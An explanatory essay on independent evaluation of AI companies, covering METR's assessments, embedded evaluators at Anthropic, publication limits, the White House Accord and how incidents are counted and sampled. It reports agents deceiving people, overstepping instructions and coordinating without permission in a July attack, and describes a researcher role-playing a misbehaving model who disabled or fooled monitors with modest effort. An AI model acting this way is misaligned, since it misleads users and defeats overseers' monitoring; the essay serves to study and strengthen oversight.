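To assess motive, METR rated incidents by how far the agent had knowingly gone beyond its instructions and how hard it had tried to avoid being caught. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power. The motive was therefore mostly an excessive desire to complete the task, which also describes the July agents fairly well.

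The July attack is consistent with both of METR's main conclusions, since the agents coordinated without permission and OpenAI traced the attack to them once its staff investigated. But the reassuring conclusion depends on a company investigating, and OpenAI's staff had let the test continue after finding the message board in June.

METR's most direct test of monitoring was at Anthropic, where a METR researcher spent weeks with access to internal systems. The researcher played the part of a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the attempts almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that the monitors would be very hard for current models to defeat, because those models have to reason in writing.

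This is better evidence than a company's description of its monitors, but it covers only one of the four companies. It also depends on models continuing to write out their plans and on the company monitoring those plans everywhere its agents run.

METR can run the same tests on every developer's models, which makes its results easier to compare than the companies' own figures. The incidents are less comparable because some companies search for them more thoroughly than others. The report also covers only February and March 2026. METR wants to repeat such assessments periodically to track each company as a whole, rather than assess one model at its release.

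### Accenture and the question of who pays

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who would work continuously inside an AI company, with access comparable to an employee's. They could watch models during training, follow decisions and talk to staff. In his essay of 12 September, Amodei promised to bring them into Anthropic, and Altman said OpenAI would give evaluators similar access.

On 18 September, Anthropic announced the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. It also says that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. The deal isn't exclusive, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns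 with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture will do similar work for other developers.

AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, although Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". Accenture has a large business interest in Anthropic's success. In 2025 the two companies agreed to train 30,000 people on Claude to help Accenture's clients use it, and Accenture sells a security product that runs on Claude. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety* reports that Accenture expected its work with its main AI partners, including Anthropic and OpenAI, to more than double in a year.

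On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what should make an evaluator independent. They wanted evaluators to have no significant other business with frontier developers, to accept no payment that depended on their findings, and not to be owned or governed by developers. Accenture seems to fail the first condition.

Anthropic's argument for Accenture is that the firm knows how companies use AI in practice. Someone who has installed agents in banks may indeed spot problems that a specialist in model testing would miss. But Accenture could lose business if it reported that Claude was unsafe. US law lets companies pay their own financial auditors but stops those auditors from selling them many kinds of consulting. A similar rule would make sense here.

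METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, according to METR's *Featured Research*, though developers give it access and free use of their models. By August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it can pay its own staff. It says none of its funding comes from AI companies or their executives. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Even with donor funding, METR also needs the companies to keep inviting it in.

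### Six people inside Anthropic

METR's team started at Anthropic in October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

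The exclusion of customer data is the most serious of these limits for anyone hoping to monitor the whole fleet. METR can examine Anthropic's internal agents and safety practices, but it can't read what customers' agents are doing. If the fraudster used Claude, METR would have to ask Anthropic's staff about him. But the exclusion also avoids another dispute like the one over ChatGPT users' conversations.

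Withholding the architecture is also awkward, because METR relied on information about architecture when it concluded that models have to write down their reasoning. A short statement from Anthropic about each new model might be enough, but METR would have to trust it.

Jacob Krell, who argued for near-miss reports under SAFE, thinks the team is far too small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Employee-level access gives the six evaluators an employee's volume of documents to read, and they must also design their own tests. Krell calls the arrangement a pilot and wants more evaluators as models become more capable. He is probably right that six people can't cover Anthropic, but they can choose what to look at, whereas METR had to work from OpenAI's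 selections for much of the July investigation.

Measures to protect secrets could also prevent METR from comparing companies. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the six evaluators at Anthropic are kept separate from their METR colleagues. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that companies and evaluators also discussed having developers' staff watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once.

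The companies' worry is reasonable, because someone who moved between Anthropic and OpenAI every week would know much that each wants to keep from the other. METR also had two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but an evaluator that held several developers' secrets would be an obvious target.

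Suppose METR's team at Anthropic found that test agents could write to a shared package store, as OpenAI's agents did. A separate METR team at OpenAI might have no way to learn of this until Anthropic agreed to share it or METR published it. The teams could at least use the same tests and definitions so that their published results were comparable.

If a colleague is observing the evaluators, an engineer may be less willing to tell them about an ignored alert. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

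### What the evaluators may publish

Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon promised them "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over publication. Reuters also saw a contract, of a kind developers already use with some evaluators, that can stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

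Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said that it redacted confidential information but didn't seek to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

Anthropic's position had softened by 15 October, when it described three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve |
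| Second | More information | No approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which evaluators may dispute in public |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as the second |

METR is in the third tier. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says its other partnerships are at an early stage and give partners more limited access and publication rights than METR has. This seems to apply to Accenture too, despite September's promise of access similar to an employee's.

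Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information, such as details of computing power and training, would help attackers or is commercially sensitive. But the same details may show how dangerous a model is. METR can publicly disagree with a redaction without revealing what Anthropic withheld. Readers would then know there was a dispute but could not judge who was right.

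### METR's November assessment

METR's work on Anthropic's August risk report shows why access is useful. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR read a private version, in which Anthropic expressed less certainty. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

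METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public wording, "less than two". That wording matched Anthropic's central estimate, but nobody could have discovered from the public report that the wording made the result sound more clearly below a threshold than Anthropic's own analysis did.

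METR went further than it had in the spring, when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that the section relied heavily on non-public evidence, including an internal survey and Anthropic's own tests. METR had seen some of that evidence through other projects, but it didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

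Brinsa complains that in November the public got the conclusion without the evidence. The complaint is fair, since readers now have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. Relying on METR is still an improvement, because it has less to gain from a flattering figure. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's calculation, and Anthropic expects developers to work with several evaluators at once.

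### What the White House Accord adds

Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI joined Anthropic and OpenAI in promising outside scrutiny when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, and stop them from hacking other systems.
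2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from everyone else.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, although President Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also doesn't appoint a common auditor or choose a testing method. Six companies could therefore hire six auditors who count different things. The companies did agree to meet regularly to set standards, and the proposed Standards Authority might eventually accredit the auditors.

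Under the accord, the outside auditor reports to the company's own board. This could be useful if staff have ignored a warning, because a director can ask why a test is still running. But Hugging Face or a rival developer wouldn't learn anything from these reports. For a combined view of incidents across developers, it would help more if the six auditors had to use the same definition of an incident and publish their counts in the same format.

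### Tens of thousands of incidents and six published cases

Axios reported on 26 September that AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. OpenAI has published six cases and a new framework for disclosing them. Comparing the two figures does not show how much OpenAI withholds, because the larger figure covers several companies and the two count different things.

An incident under investigation may turn out to be a false alarm, like about half the alerts Uber's staff reviewed. Many incidents may also share one cause, as in the attack on Hugging Face. A published case, by contrast, may combine thousands of events.

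Suppose a company is investigating 20,000 incidents (all numbers here are invented) and half are false alarms. If each underlying fault caused an average of 40 of the remaining 10,000 incidents, there are 250 faults to fix. Six published cases might describe the six worst faults, or the six that outsiders already knew about.

Neither figure comes with the number of tasks the agents carried out, so we can't calculate a rate from either. The 10,000 real incidents would be one in every 1,000 tasks if the agents carried out 10 million tasks, but one in a million if they carried out 10 billion. Even if the number of tasks were known, the rate would depend on how many of them the company had checked.

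The figures also can't show whether agents are getting worse. More cases next year might mean only that OpenAI's disclosure framework covers more events, and more investigations might mean that companies installed better monitors after July.

An evaluator inside the company could make these figures more useful by asking for the number of tasks, the share of them that the company monitored, and the numbers of alerts, confirmed incidents and separate causes. It could then draw a random sample of the unpublished incidents and report whether the six cases were typical. OpenAI would have to disclose little more than it already does, because the evaluator could publish the totals without describing the incidents.

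### Evidence from users and public transcripts

Outsiders can collect some evidence without a developer's permission. Users complain when an agent deletes their files, and many post the conversation. The Loss of Control Observatory found its 698 incidents in such posts. METR's list of incidents draws on published company reports, METR's own tests and cases that companies disclosed privately.

User reports have the same bias as the early reports about dabigatran, so a newly released model may draw more complaints than an older one that behaves just as badly. A popular model will also draw more complaints than an obscure one. Press coverage can prompt many similar reports, and some users will mistake an ordinary error for deception.

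Users also report only what they notice. If an agent falsely claims to have tested some software, the user may find out when the software fails, but a user who never finds out won't report it. Collections of complaints are therefore likely to underrepresent successful deceptions relative to clumsy ones.

Posted transcripts are better evidence than complaints because outsiders can read what the agent wrote. But people choose what to post, can edit it, and may leave out the prompt that provoked the behaviour. Businesses rarely post transcripts. Some research projects publish whole conversations recorded with users' permission. This avoids part of the problem, but the projects attract people who want to test a model's limits, as Anthropic found when it ran Clio on two of these collections.

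Even a biased collection can help test a company's monitoring. Suppose researchers find 200 posted conversations in which one developer's agent clearly deceived its user. The developer checks its own records and finds that its monitors had flagged 50 of them, or 25%. This would show that the monitors miss many cases obvious enough for users to notice, though not how often the agent deceives people. The share of all deception that the monitors flag might well be lower than 25%, because subtle deception is harder to detect.

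METR couldn't run this check alone at Anthropic because it can't see customer data. Anthropic's staff would have to search for the conversations and give METR the result. METR could include some invented conversations in the list to see whether the staff reported matches that didn't exist. It would be harder to catch staff who overlooked real matches, unless METR's researchers had first used Claude through ordinary customer accounts and kept copies of those conversations.

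### What an investigator can and can't check

A few people can check an enormous number of records by sampling them. Suppose an evaluator reads 1,000 randomly chosen traces and finds no deception. If 0.3% of all traces contained deception, a sample of that size would contain no cases only about 5% of the time (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05), so the evaluator can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 0.3%.

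But if a fleet produces ten million traces a month, a rate just below 0.3% would still mean nearly 30,000 deceptive ones. A sample of 1,000 can rule out a common problem but provides little evidence about a rare one. The calculation also assumes that the evaluator would recognise deception when reading it, which is doubtful if the agent has falsified the trace.

Comparing traces with independent records, such as network logs, can expose gaps and falsehoods that a sample of traces would miss. METR found gaps this way when it investigated the July attack. An evaluator allowed to look inside only one company will sometimes need another company's logs, which Anthropic's access rules can't provide.

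Access doesn't help evaluators when nobody made or kept the records. Even an employee's access wouldn't have restored the July entries that container restarts erased. Evaluators also can't recover a customer's prompts under zero retention, or the activity of a model that someone runs on a private computer. Private interviews can fill some gaps about what staff did, such as why they let a test continue, but people forget and have reasons to protect themselves.

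An embedded evaluator has one advantage over an investigator who arrives after an attack. An evaluator who is present during a test can notice that the test's traces disappear when a container restarts, and ask the company to copy them elsewhere before anything goes wrong.
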